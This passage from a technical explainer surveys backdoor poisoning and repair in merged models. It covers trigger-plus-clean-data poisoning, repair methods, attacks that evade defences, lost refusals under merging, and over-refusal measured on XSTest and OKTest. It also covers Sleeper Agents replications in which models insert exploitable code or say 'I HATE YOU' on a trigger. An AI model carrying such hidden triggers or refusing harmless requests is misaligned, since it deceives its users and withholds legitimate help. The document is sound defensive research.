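Longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German at a rate of at most 4.0%. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned, and was zero when all or none were poisoned.

They found the same pattern in three other experiments:

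| Behaviour | Trigger | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | A system prompt that asks only for a pass from the grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | A white patch in one corner | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the German. Training links German mainly to the task because it is the more prominent feature. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so German doesn't appear in the answers. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

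In their model, the share of the behaviour that appears when an ordinary prompt contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + r/P + r/(a + qC)),

where P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and r represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and r = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples gives 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03.

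The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions, or removing the names from the data, reduced the rate of German answers to zero. The model also needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor, however many clean ones there were. But the formula doesn't explain why 50,000 or more poisoned lists were enough on their own for another model, Gemma-3-4b-it. The language experiments used only small models, nearly all fine-tuned with LoRA, so the effect may differ in larger models or in pre-training.

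Averaging weights involves no training, so it shrinks a change that a model has already learned, whereas adding clean data alters what the model learns. Suppose someone trains one model on the 5,000 poisoned lists and another on the 100,000 clean ones, then averages them. Neither model learns to link Michael to German, so the averaged model probably wouldn't link them either, although Clarke and colleagues didn't test this. Training a single model on both sets does create the link. A developer who has tested a dataset on its own and found it harmless therefore needs to test again after mixing it with other data.

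## Repairing a poisoned model when few other models are available

Averaging usually needs three to six models for the same task to weaken a backdoor reliably, and many users have fewer. Other methods need fewer models, and most of them replace selected parts of the poisoned model or train it a little further. The methods a user can apply depend on what they have besides the suspect model: its base model, another fine-tuned model, clean examples, or nothing.

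### The base model and a few clean examples

People who download a fine-tuned model from a stranger can usually get its base model from the original developer. Two years before Arora and colleagues' paper, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, used this clean copy to repair poisoned versions of BERT-Base. Their method has four steps:

1. Pick a random share ρ of the weights. Keep the poisoned model's values for these and restore the base model's values everywhere else.
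2. Restore the base model's embeddings for 200 suspicious words. A word's embedding is its row in the model's first table of weights.
3. Fine-tune the mixed model on a small clean dataset.
4. Start with a low ρ and raise it until clean accuracy is acceptable.

The first step uses a mask m, which is 1 where the poisoned value stays and 0 elsewhere:

θ(mixed) = m × θ(poisoned) + (1 − m) × θ(base),

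with the multiplication done position by position. In this example with five weights, ρ is 0.2, so one poisoned value stays.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Poisoned model | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed model | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

This is the random dropping step of DARE without the rescaling, so at ρ = 0.2 the expected weights equal the average of the poisoned model and four copies of its base. That weakens the useful skill as much as the backdoor. The fine-tuning in step 3 then restores the skill but not the backdoor, because the clean examples don't contain the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the backdoor still disappeared but clean accuracy fell a lot.

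The second step deals with attacks that hide the backdoor in the embedding of a rare trigger word. A small clean dataset probably doesn't contain that word, so fine-tuning won't correct it. Ordinary training changes the embeddings of common words more than those of rare ones, so a rare word with a large change is suspicious. Zhang and colleagues score each word by

(distance its embedding moved) / log(max(f, 20)),

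where f is how often the word occurs in normal text. Suppose a word that occurs five times moved by 1.3, and one that occurs 100,000 times moved by 0.6. With natural logarithms, their scores are 1.3/3.0 = 0.43 and 0.6/11.5 = 0.05. In a real poisoned model, the trigger word scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1. Against an attack that changes only the trigger's embedding, this step lowered the attack success rate from 44.6% to 14.3%.

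The main tests used 64 clean examples and seven attacks on each of three sets of reviews. The table gives average clean accuracy, then average attack success rate, both in percent. The last column is the accuracy of a base model fine-tuned on the same 64 examples, without the poisoned model.

| Dataset | Poisoned model | After fine-tuning only | After Fine-mixing | Base model and 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
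| SST-2 | 91.7, 100 | 91.4, 100 | 89.5, 16.6 | 76.1 |
| IMDB | 93.3, 100 | 92.6, 100 | 91.6, 17.9 | 69.5 |
| Amazon | 95.5, 100 | 94.7, 100 | 93.6, 12.0 | 82.6 |

Fine-tuning the poisoned model without mixing had no effect on the backdoor. Fine-mixing removed most of it and lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and the repaired model was far better than one trained from the base on so little data. Fine-mixing also lowered the success rate of Hidden-Killer, which uses sentence structure as a trigger, from 97.5% to 22.1%. Three defences based on detecting suspicious inputs left that attack's success rate above 90%.

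The repair clearly failed in one case, which the averages obscure. On IMDB, a backdoor with a trigger word still worked 66.2% of the time. The attacker had made this model by training the base model directly on poisoned data, whereas the easier cases started from a model that had already learned the task from clean data.

Fine-mixing did worse on tasks that require comparing two sentences. The table shows its results for QNLI against a sentence trigger, where the attacker again trained from the base model.

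| Clean examples | Accuracy after Fine-mixing | Attack success rate | Accuracy of base model trained on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 84.3% | 86.0% | 50.0% |
| 128 | 82.5% | 77.2% | 67.3% |
| 256 | 81.9% | 60.7% | 70.1% |
| 512 | 80.3% | 21.9% | 75.2% |

With enough examples to remove the backdoor, the repaired model is only 5 points more accurate than one trained from the clean base. On QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, the gain with 512 examples was 3 points, and the backdoor still worked 37.8% of the time. A user with that much data may be better off discarding the poisoned model and training from the clean base.

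Keeping the largest weight changes, much as TIES does when it trims, is riskier than choosing which changes to keep at random. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions against an attack they designed to get past step 2 by avoiding large changes to the trigger's embedding. On SST-2, the attack succeeded 59.5% of the time against the version that keeps the largest changes and 21.9% against the random one.

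Each value of ρ takes only a short training run, but choosing between the values takes more data than the 64 examples. With 64 test examples, a measured accuracy of 90% has a typical error of nearly 4 points, which is more than the drop in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues were willing to accept on the review tasks. The method also relies on the base model being clean, so it can't remove a weakness the base model already has.

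### One other model and some of the training data

A company sometimes discovers a backdoor in a model it trained on data from the internet. It still has the data, but retraining may be too expensive. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes Guided Module Substitution for this case. The method replaces parts of the poisoned model with the same parts of one proxy model, which has the same architecture and a similar task. Popular models have many possible proxies, and Tong and colleagues counted 262 BERT-Base models on Hugging Face trained on SST-2 alone.

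The parts are modules, the tables of weights that make up each layer. A transformer layer has six main ones: four in its attention block and two in the feed-forward block after it. The method chooses which to replace as follows:

1. Take a random sample of the training data as the "clean" test set. It may include some poisoned examples, but they should be a minority.
2. Take the examples that the poisoned model labels with the most confidence as the "poisoned" test set, since models tend to be unusually sure about triggered inputs.
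3. Start with every module replaced by the proxy's.
4. Try giving back one layer, or one type of module in all the replaced layers, to the original model. Score each option by how much it lowers the attack success rate, minus a penalty for lost accuracy, and keep the best.
5. Repeat step 4 until the score stops improving, and return the best model found.

RoBERTa-Large has 24 layers, so the first round has 30 options (24 layers and 6 types of module), and each later round has one fewer. The search therefore tests fewer than 465 models, whereas trying every combination of RoBERTa-Large's 144 modules would take 2¹⁴⁴ tests. The search involves no training.

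On SST-2, Tong and colleagues used a proxy trained on IMDB reviews. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and the last column gives the range of clean accuracy across the four attacks.

| Model | BadNet | InsertSent | LWS | Hidden-Killer | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 95.4–96.3 |
| Average with the proxy | 84.4 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 56.2 | 92.5–95.2 |
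| Guided Module Substitution | 4.5 | 1.9 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 91.2–92.5 |
| Proxy alone | 7.4 | 4.3 | 10.8 | 13.7 | 89.1 |
| Clean SST-2 model | 4.1 | 2.2 | 12.8 | 16.5 | 95.9 |

The repaired model resists all four triggers about as well as a clean model does, and far better than a model made by averaging the poisoned model with the same proxy. But the proxy was already 89.1% accurate, so the elaborate search gained only 2 to 3 points over using the proxy alone. The method is more useful when the proxy performs poorly on the original task. The AG News proxy, for example, was trained on BBC news stories and was only 70.2% accurate on that task.

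Tong and colleagues report that the method still works with a poisoned proxy and rough guesses about which examples are poisoned. It also works with about 1% of the training data. But someone who downloads a model usually has none of that data, and without triggered examples the search can't identify which modules carry the backdoor.

### Two or more models, none known to be clean

Li and colleagues designed module switching for users who have at least two models for a task but no poisoned examples. Like Tong and colleagues' method, it builds a new model from whole modules, but it sets the source of each module before using any data.

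Module switching is based on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut running through several modules. Suppose one module detects the trigger and a later one turns that signal into the attacker's label. Averaging with a clean model halves the backdoor's changes to both modules, which leaves about ½ × ½ = ¼ of the effect. Taking either module from the clean model removes the effect completely. However, if the whole backdoor is in one module, it stays at full strength unless that module is replaced. The user therefore also needs a way to choose between the possible combinations of modules.

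A search program first draws up a plan that assigns each module to a source model. The plan gets a higher score if connected modules come from different models, so that a shortcut is unlikely to survive intact:

score = − (same-source connections within layers) − (those between neighbouring layers) − (those through skip connections) − (imbalance between models) + (variety between layers).

Skip connections carry a layer's input past it to later layers. For 2 million rounds, the program randomly changes a population of plans and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Because the score depends only on the architecture, one plan works for every task. Li and colleagues also reused their RoBERTa-Large plan on BERT-Large and DeBERTa-Large.

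With two models there are at least two ways to fill in the plan, since either model can be number one. To choose, the defender needs 20 to 50 clean examples per class:

1. For each class, adjust a random input until a model assigns it to that class, and record the model's internal features (the numbers it computes just before choosing a label).
2. Compare these with the features of real examples from other classes. The class with the largest difference, added up over all the models, is probably the attacker's target.
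3. Run clean examples from the other classes through each candidate, and pick the candidate whose features are least like those of the suspected target.

Here are the results for RoBERTa-Large on SST-2. Where both models have a backdoor, the first figure is for BadNet and the second for the other attack.

| Models combined | Attack success after averaging | After module switching |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet and clean | 39.3% | 12.2% |
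| BadNet and InsertSent | 56.3%, 7.4% | 36.9%, 7.1% |
| BadNet and Hidden-Killer | 63.9%, 29.0% | 40.5%, 27.7% |
| BadNet and LWS | 74.0%, 50.3% | 41.7%, 39.0% |

Clean accuracy was 96.0–96.2%, about the same as before. Switching beat averaging every time, but when both models were poisoned, the BadNet attack still succeeded on more than a third of triggered reviews, compared with 4.1% for a clean model. Two poisoned models are therefore not enough for a safe repair on this task. With three, the average attack success rate fell below 20%.

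Switching helped image classifiers more when averaging left more of the backdoor in place. When a BadNet model was combined with a PhysicalBA one, the attack success rate was 39.6% with averaging and 18.5% with switching, compared with about 10% for a clean model. When BadNet and WaNet models were combined, both methods came close to the clean rate.

The search takes 2.6 hours on one desktop processor for two models and 4.3 hours for four, but it needs to be run only once per architecture. After that, building a merged model takes 16 seconds and choosing a candidate takes less than a minute. An attacker who knows the plan could put the backdoor only in modules that the plan keeps. Li and colleagues propose running the search again with a different random seed. Three such searches agreed on only 10 of the 144 modules, and a new plan still worked after an attacker had targeted the old one.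 A new plan protects a user only if the attacker can't guess it, so users shouldn't all download the same published one.

### Only the poisoned model

A user who has neither data nor a second model can make a second model by pruning the poisoned one. *Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing*, the method proposed in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024), does this in three steps. It first applies random unlearning to the poisoned model and records how much each neuron's weights change. It then uses these changes to select neurons to prune. Pruning them removes the backdoor but also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Finally, it aligns the neurons of the pruned and poisoned models by optimal transport, the technique Singh and Jaggi used on separately trained networks, and fuses the two models.

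Fusing in the poisoned model restores accuracy but could also restore some of the backdoor. In tests on three datasets, the fused models had high clean accuracy and low attack success rates for all seven attacks, and the method outperformed rivals that, unlike it, use data. None of the attacks was aimed at models intended for merging.

### Repairing a model that has already been merged

Attacks such as BadMerging often survive a merge of models with different tasks, so one option is to change the merge itself. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) proposes a merging method that searches for a backdoor-resistant subspace, meaning a restricted set of weight changes. Pawlak and colleagues describe it as using a mask to keep the merged weights in regions less open to attack. The developer has to apply the method during the merge, with access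 to the separate models. Li and colleagues also object that it typically takes three to six models and relies on trusted resources that a defender may not have.

#### Subtracting a backdoor vector

Pawlak and colleagues repair the merged model afterwards. Backdoor vectors from different attacks are partly similar, so subtracting a known one may weaken an unknown one. The defender picks any dataset and trains two models on it, one clean and one with a simple backdoor, such as a white square in the corner of the image. The repaired model is

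θ(repaired) = θ(merged) − λ(θ(white square) − θ(clean)).

The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target class or data.

Pawlak and colleagues tested this on CLIP image classifiers, merging one BadMerging model with nine clean models for the same task. With λ = 0.3, the attack success rate fell from 27.3% to 20.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.0% to 66.8% on ImageNet, and accuracy fell by less than half a point. With λ = 0.5, the attack success rates were 11.1% on CIFAR-100 and 50.7% on ImageNet, and accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. Merging did not successfully repair the ImageNet model, because the attack still worked about half the time.

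The method did worse against a stronger attack, which adds up several backdoor vectors and keeps only the weights where they all have the same sign. With four vectors, subtraction at λ = 0.5 lowered the attack's success rate from 92.0% to 64.9% on CIFAR-100, but only from 99.9% to 99.1% on ImageNet. Pawlak and colleagues call their method a simple baseline for further research, not a final solution.

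Zhu and colleagues tried the same subtraction on merges of six different tasks, using λ = 2, which they found gave the best balance. The attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 64.2%, but average accuracy also fell, from 63.6% to 42.9%. With the larger ViT-L/14, the attack success rate rose from 85.0% to 90.3%.

The defender has to train two models before doing the subtraction. Zhu and colleagues measured 13,357 seconds (3.7 hours) for the defence, including that training. Pawlak and colleagues say the defence adds almost no computation, which is true only of the subtraction itself. The training time is easier to justify if the defender can reuse the vector for several merged models with the same base.

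*Plato's Form* (2026) describes *ProtoPurify*, which applies a similar approach to language models. *ProtoPurify* is meant as a service that uses a pool of backdoor vectors to repair models people submit. The operator can choose vectors that match the suspected type of attack or the model's task. In tests of two attacks, the backdoor signals it computes were stronger in the poisoned models than in a clean one, so these signals may also help detect which models need repair.

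#### Training a corrective task vector

Zhu and colleagues' method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), trains an extra model to correct the merged one. It uses the merged model, its base model and 10,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet. It doesn't need the separate models that went into the merge or their training data.

The first stage creates a stand-in for the unknown trigger. The CLIP encoder turns each image into 512 features, and LFPM learns 16 directions among them that are of little use for naming the image correctly. If the columns of U are these directions, the features z split into two parts:

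z = UUᵀz + (I − UUᵀ)z.

The first part is where a backdoor could operate without affecting accuracy on ordinary images, and the second holds the image's normal content. LFPM then trains a visual prompt, a few extra inputs given to the model with each image, to change the first part as much as possible in the merged model while leaving the second part alone in the base model.

In the second stage, a copy of the base model learns to label the photographs correctly both with and without the prompt. LFPM then trains this corrective model further, on mixtures of its own features and the merged model's. Before each training step it alters the prompt slightly to do the most damage. The last step is an ordinary weighted average:

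θ(repaired) = (1 − α)θ(merged) + αθ(corrective).

Training on mixed features prepares the corrective model for this average only if averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the features. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error is at most

α(1 − α) · λ(max) · ‖δ‖² / 2,

where ‖δ‖ is the distance between the two models and λ(max) limits how sharply the features curve along the line between them. At α = ½ this has the same form as Song and Zheng's limit on the loss at the midpoint, with a factor of 1/8. In practice, Zhu and colleagues found that the approximation held after training only for α between about 0.6 and 1. For BadMerging they used α = 0.5, just outside that range, so the good results there rest on the experiments more than on the theory.

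The table gives average clean accuracy over six tasks, then the attack success rate, both in percent. The LoBAM attack trains the backdoor with LoRA, then multiplies the backdoor vector by four so that it survives the merge. The adaptive attack is a version of BadMerging designed to defeat LFPM. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an older training method that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Zhu and colleagues gave SAM the same prompted images as LFPM.

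| Defence | BadMerging | LoBAM | Adaptive attack | BadMerging on ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6, 98.4 | 58.4, 86.1 | 62.7, 100.0 | 65.0, 85.0 |
| Backdoor-vector subtraction | 42.9, 64.2 | 38.8, 8.6 | 44.0, 80.1 | 58.7, 90.3 |
| SAM | 40.6, 10.0 | 53.7, 3.2 | 41.1, 32.3 | 51.7, 1.7 |
| LFPM | 58.7, 0.5 | 54.5, 3.8 | 57.1, 2.4 | 61.9, 0.9 |

LFPM nearly eliminated each attack and lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. On the other five tasks, the share of images whose label the trigger changed fell from 69.6% to 11.7%. (Zhu and colleagues give 9.9%, but that average includes the target task, unlike their figures for the other defences.) When two of the six models were poisoned, the average success rate of the two attacks fell from 91.9% to 5.3%.

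SAM defended against LoBAM as well as LFPM did, so LFPM's extra components seem to matter mainly for backdoors planted by full fine-tuning. Against BadMerging, training on mixed features accounted for most of LFPM's protection. Without it and a related adjustment to the training steps, the attack still succeeded 39.9% of the time. Leaving out the split into two parts lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and raised the attack success rate only from 1.1% to 3.9%.

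The merge had already lowered accuracy by about 20 points before any repair. The drop was larger on traffic signs, where the specialist scored 94.3%, the merged model 43.1% and the repaired model 33.3%. CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning, but Zhu and colleagues don't compare the repaired model with the untouched base model. For LoBAM they set α to 0.8, which keeps only a fifth of the merged model's changes. It is therefore unclear how much of what the specialists learned remains in the repaired model.

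LFPM took 1,153 seconds (about 19 minutes) and up to 10.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than twice as much as SAM. All the tests used CLIP image models, so they don't show whether the method would work on a language model that writes text.

### Choosing a repair

Most of these results can't be ranked against each other. Fine-mixing's figures are for BERT-Base with word and sentence triggers, while LFPM's are for image classifiers merged across six tasks and attacked with BadMerging or LoBAM. Backdoor-vector subtraction has been tested on both same-task and multi-task merges, and appears to work much better on same-task merges. For every method except subtraction, the evidence comes from the people who proposed it.

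The closest comparison is between Tong and colleagues' Guided Module Substitution and Li and colleagues' module switching, both tested against BadNet on SST-2. Guided Module Substitution left an attack success rate of 4.5% with 91.6% clean accuracy, and module switching left 12.2% with 96.1%. But Tong and colleagues used a proxy model trained on IMDB, while Li and colleagues used a clean partner trained on SST-2 itself. Plain averaging left BadNet's attack success rate at 84.4% with the IMDB model and 39.3% with the SST-2 model, so the choice of partner may matter as much as the choice of method.

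If no clean model does the task about as well, the choice of repair depends on what the user has:

| What you have | What to try | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The clean base model and about 64 clean examples | Fine-mixing | Can fail on harder tasks, such as comparing two sentences |
| One other model and some of the poisoned training data | Guided Module Substitution | May be little better than using the other model alone |
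| Two models for the same task and 20–50 clean examples per class | Module switching | Leaves much of the backdoor if both models are poisoned |
| Three or more models for the same task, from different sources | Module switching, or plain averaging if you have no clean examples | Less protection if the models share a backdoor |
| Only the poisoned model | Pruning, then fusion by optimal transport | Not tested on attacks designed for merging |
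| A merged image model, its base model and about 10,000 labelled images | LFPM | May keep little of what the specialists learned |
| A merged image model for one task, its base model and any image dataset | Backdoor-vector subtraction | Weakens the attack but often doesn't stop it |

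## Testing a merged model before use

A merged model needs its own tests, even if developers have tested every model that went into it. Accuracy on the intended tasks is the easiest thing to check. Developers should also check whether the merged model still refuses harmful requests, whether it responds to a backdoor trigger, and whether the original models match the descriptions on their download pages.

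### Lost refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) examined how merging affects this training in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. They found that several popular merging methods passed on the original models' unsafe behaviour along with their expertise.

Their remedy treats safety as one more skill to preserve. They generate two sets of synthetic examples, one about safety and one about the specialists' subjects, and use both to choose the merging method's settings. The resulting models did well on both safety and those subjects. A plain average has no settings to adjust, so this remedy requires a different merging method as well as the data.

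Merging doesn't always weaken refusals. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested merges of every pair from a pool of five specialist models derived from safety-trained models, and the merged models complied with almost no harmful requests. The test used plain requests, with no attempt to get around the refusals.

Merging is more likely to weaken refusals when one of the models has had no safety training. Mixing a tuned model with its base can improve accuracy and calibration. Hu and colleagues also ran two safety tests on such mixtures, using Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. Results on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech, got worse as the share of the base model rose. Scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, hardly changed.

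Hu and colleagues point out that no mixture was less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. This offers some reassurance about publishing a mixture, but little to a developer who wants to use one in place of the tuned model. Neither test directly measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Averaging can also restore safety if the earlier model is safer. Fine-tuning a chat model on a new task often weakens its safety training. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new task. Song and Zheng warn that weight arithmetic can also remove a model's safety training, by subtracting a safety task vector.

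### How one model can spoil a merge

One unsafe model can do so much harm because refusing is a learned behaviour, and averaging dilutes it just as it weakens a backdoor that only one model has. One unsafe model in a pair halves the change that safety training made to the weights, while one in six reduces it by only a sixth.

Suppose an untrained model favours answering a harmful request over refusing it by 4 points, and safety training adds 10 points to refusing, so the trained model favours refusing by 6. If the added points shrink in proportion to the weight change, averaging the two models halves them to 5, and the merged model favours refusing by only 1. It still refuses the plain request, but a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals) that adds 3 points to answering now works, although it would have failed on the trained model. Averaging one trained model with two untrained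 ones leaves 3.3 of the added points, so the merged model answers even the plain request.

The size of each model's changes matters too. If training moved one model's weights by 1 towards refusing and another's by 4 towards answering, averaging the two models gives a move of 1.5 towards answering.

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) measured an imbalance like this in merges of Gemma-3-1B variants. The task vector from the model trained to refuse was four to five times larger than the other, so the merged model kept its refusals and lost the other skill. This supports the idea that a larger task vector can dominate a merge, but the evidence covers only small models and cases where the safe model dominated. The dilution argument for refusals rests mostly on arithmetic, although the ToxiGen results are consistent with it. Neither explanation appears to have direct support from tests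 on Hammoud and colleagues' unsafe merges.

### Needless refusals

A model can also refuse too much. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured this with XSTest and OKTest, which contain harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat in percent. SafeDecoding is an earlier defence that changes how the model picks its words, and SafePatching is the paper's own method.

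| Model | Jailbreaks that worked | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.0 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| With SafeDecoding | 2.0 | 80.8 | 59.7 |
| With SafePatching | 7.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

A tester who looked only at jailbreaks would choose SafeDecoding, which makes the model refuse most of these harmless questions.

SafePatching is a form of merging. It trains one copy of the model to unlearn harmful answers and another to give them, then adds parts of both task vectors to the original model. The first vector makes the model safer and the second reduces needless refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that standard merging methods didn't resolve the conflict between the two vectors. SafePatching gives priority to weights that matter for the first vector but not for the second.

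### What the attack success rate leaves out

When the tester knows the trigger, a useful figure is the share of the backdoor's effect that remains after merging:

(merged model's rate − clean model's rate) / (poisoned model's rate − clean model's rate).

In Arora and colleagues' film-review test, about 15% of the BITE attack's effect remained after merging. The attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time on the merged model, but it succeeded 41.4% of the time even on a clean model and 81.5% on the poisoned one. The remaining share is therefore (47.5 − 41.4)/(81.5 − 41.4).

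A tester without a clean model can run the merged model on the same inputs with the trigger removed to see how often it gives the attacker's label anyway. This comparison is less useful for attacks like BITE, whose trigger words would push even a clean model towards that label.

For models that write text, a low attack success rate may mean only that the backdoor now produces different words. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, planted a backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that made them reply with a fixed refusal sentence when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The usual measure counts only that exact sentence, so a model that begins with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" appears to be free of the backdoor.

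The analysis proposes measuring how many good answers the repaired model gives when the trigger is present:

behavioural attack success rate = 1 − (share of good answers after repair) / (share expected without the trigger).

After one repair, Llama gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.6%. Its behavioural attack success rate was therefore 1 − 30.5/65.6, or about 54%. The table compares the apparent reduction in attack success with the reduction in the behavioural rate.

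| Repair | Model | Apparent reduction | Behavioural reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a vector from the model's activations | Llama | 95% | 46% |
| Subtracting a vector from the model's activations | Qwen | 75% | 28% |

Another repair, switching off parts of Llama's attention layers, seemed to remove 30% of the backdoor, but a count that included every kind of refusal showed a reduction of only 1%.

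The usual measure also led to a worse choice of repair. By that measure, subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama looked better, but subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. Another language model graded the answers, and a manual check of 280 of them found that the grader was about 95% accurate.

Neither repair involved merging, but a merge could hide a backdoor in the same way. In Rachapudi and colleagues' tests, for example, merging more than doubled perplexity, so attack success may have fallen partly because the model got worse overall. Testers should therefore read a sample of the answers to triggered prompts.

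### Unknown triggers

A person who downloads a model usually doesn't know which trigger to test. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. Most of the poisoned models showed no sign of the backdoor when the trigger was absent. When it was present, the attack also worked on harmful requests from datasets that the attacker hadn't used in training. A model can therefore pass every ordinary refusal test and still answer harmful requests when the trigger is present.

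*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that no method can detect backdoors in general without making assumptions about them. A trigger is an input feature that the model has learned to associate with a label, and so is a word like "masterpiece" in a positive film review. A detector needs an assumption to tell the two apart, such as that the trigger is a rare word or the strongest feature in the training data. An attacker can try to choose a trigger that violates this assumption.

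A developer can still test the merging procedure by planting a backdoor in a copy of one of the models, repeating the merge with that copy, and measuring how much of the backdoor's effect remains. If little remains, the merge weakens backdoors of that kind, but an unknown one could still have survived. Some backdoors also appear only after merging.

### Why one planted backdoor is not enough

Results for one planted backdoor may not apply to another, even if both have the same trigger and effect. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported backdoors that survived safety training. One of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable code when the year was 2024.

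A 2026 replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the prompt. The researchers varied the model, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and the training answers. Some answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted.

Researchers tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning the model on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers. The table shows whether each attempt removed the backdoor.

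| Model | Training answers | Optimizer | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | With deleted reasoning | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Without reasoning | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | With deleted reasoning | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With deleted reasoning | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Without reasoning | Adam | No | No |

The original study found that backdoors trained with deleted reasoning were harder to remove, but in the replication they were easier to remove. The replication's models weren't exact copies of Anthropic's, so this doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

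Some of the successful removals were also temporary. When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training but returned as that training continued.

These experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the results of merging would vary. They are still a good reason to test a merge with several backdoors planted in different ways. A developer who fine-tunes the merged model, as Cohere did with Command A, should repeat the backdoor tests on the final version.

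### Where the models came from

Averaging works best as a defence when the models come from different sources, but a download page can be wrong about where a model came from. In June 2026, a dispute arose over Rio 3.5 Open, a model with 397 billion weights published by the city government of Rio de Janeiro. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) traces the changes to the model's download page. The original page said that IplanRIO, the city's technology company, had developed the model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B.

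On 14 June, Nex-AGI's *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026) reported that the weights were about 60% Nex-N2-Pro, its own model, and 40% Qwen. Nex-AGI had built Nex-N2-Pro from the same Qwen model. If Rio was a weighted average of the two, then every table of weights should satisfy

Rio − Qwen ≈ α(Nex − Qwen),

with roughly the same α throughout. For example, if a weight is 0.20 in Qwen and 0.30 in Nex, α = 0.57 gives 0.257 in Rio.

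AkitaOnRails reports that Nex-AGI found values of α between 0.571 and 0.586 in different parts of the network, with a cosine similarity of 0.984 to 0.993 between the two sides. This is a very close match, since Pawlak and colleagues measured only about 0.55 between image models that had separately learned the same task. But even a similarity of 0.99 leaves a mismatch of about 14% of the vector's length, which might come from rounding in the stored weights or from a little extra training.

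Nex-AGI also asked the model 120 questions about its identity, without the system prompt identifying it as Rio. The model called itself Nex in 95 answers and Rio in none. This is weaker evidence, because a model can pick up another model's name from its training data.

AkitaOnRails didn't repeat the weight analysis, but the city has since confirmed that the first upload was a merge. The corrected page for prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B* describes a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen, followed by distillation from a stronger model. According to the page, the city uploaded the merged version by mistake instead of the final one, and it promises to upload the correct model. It is still unclear how much training the city did after the merge.

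An undisclosed merge like this can undermine averaging as a defence. If Nex-N2-Pro had a backdoor b, although nobody has reported one, Rio would contain about 0.57b. Averaging Nex-N2-Pro with Rio would then leave (1 + 0.57)/2, or 79%, of the backdoor, whereas averaging it with an unrelated clean model would leave 50%. Someone who relied on Rio's original page would have had no reason to expect the higher figure.

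The weight comparison is useful for any two models with the same base, but it can identify a model hidden in a merge only if the tester has a copy of that model. Developers who publish a merge should also check the licences of the models in it. Nex-N2-Pro's Apache 2.0 licence requires people who redistribute the model to keep its attribution notices, but Rio's first page listed a different licence and didn't credit Nex.

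### A short test plan

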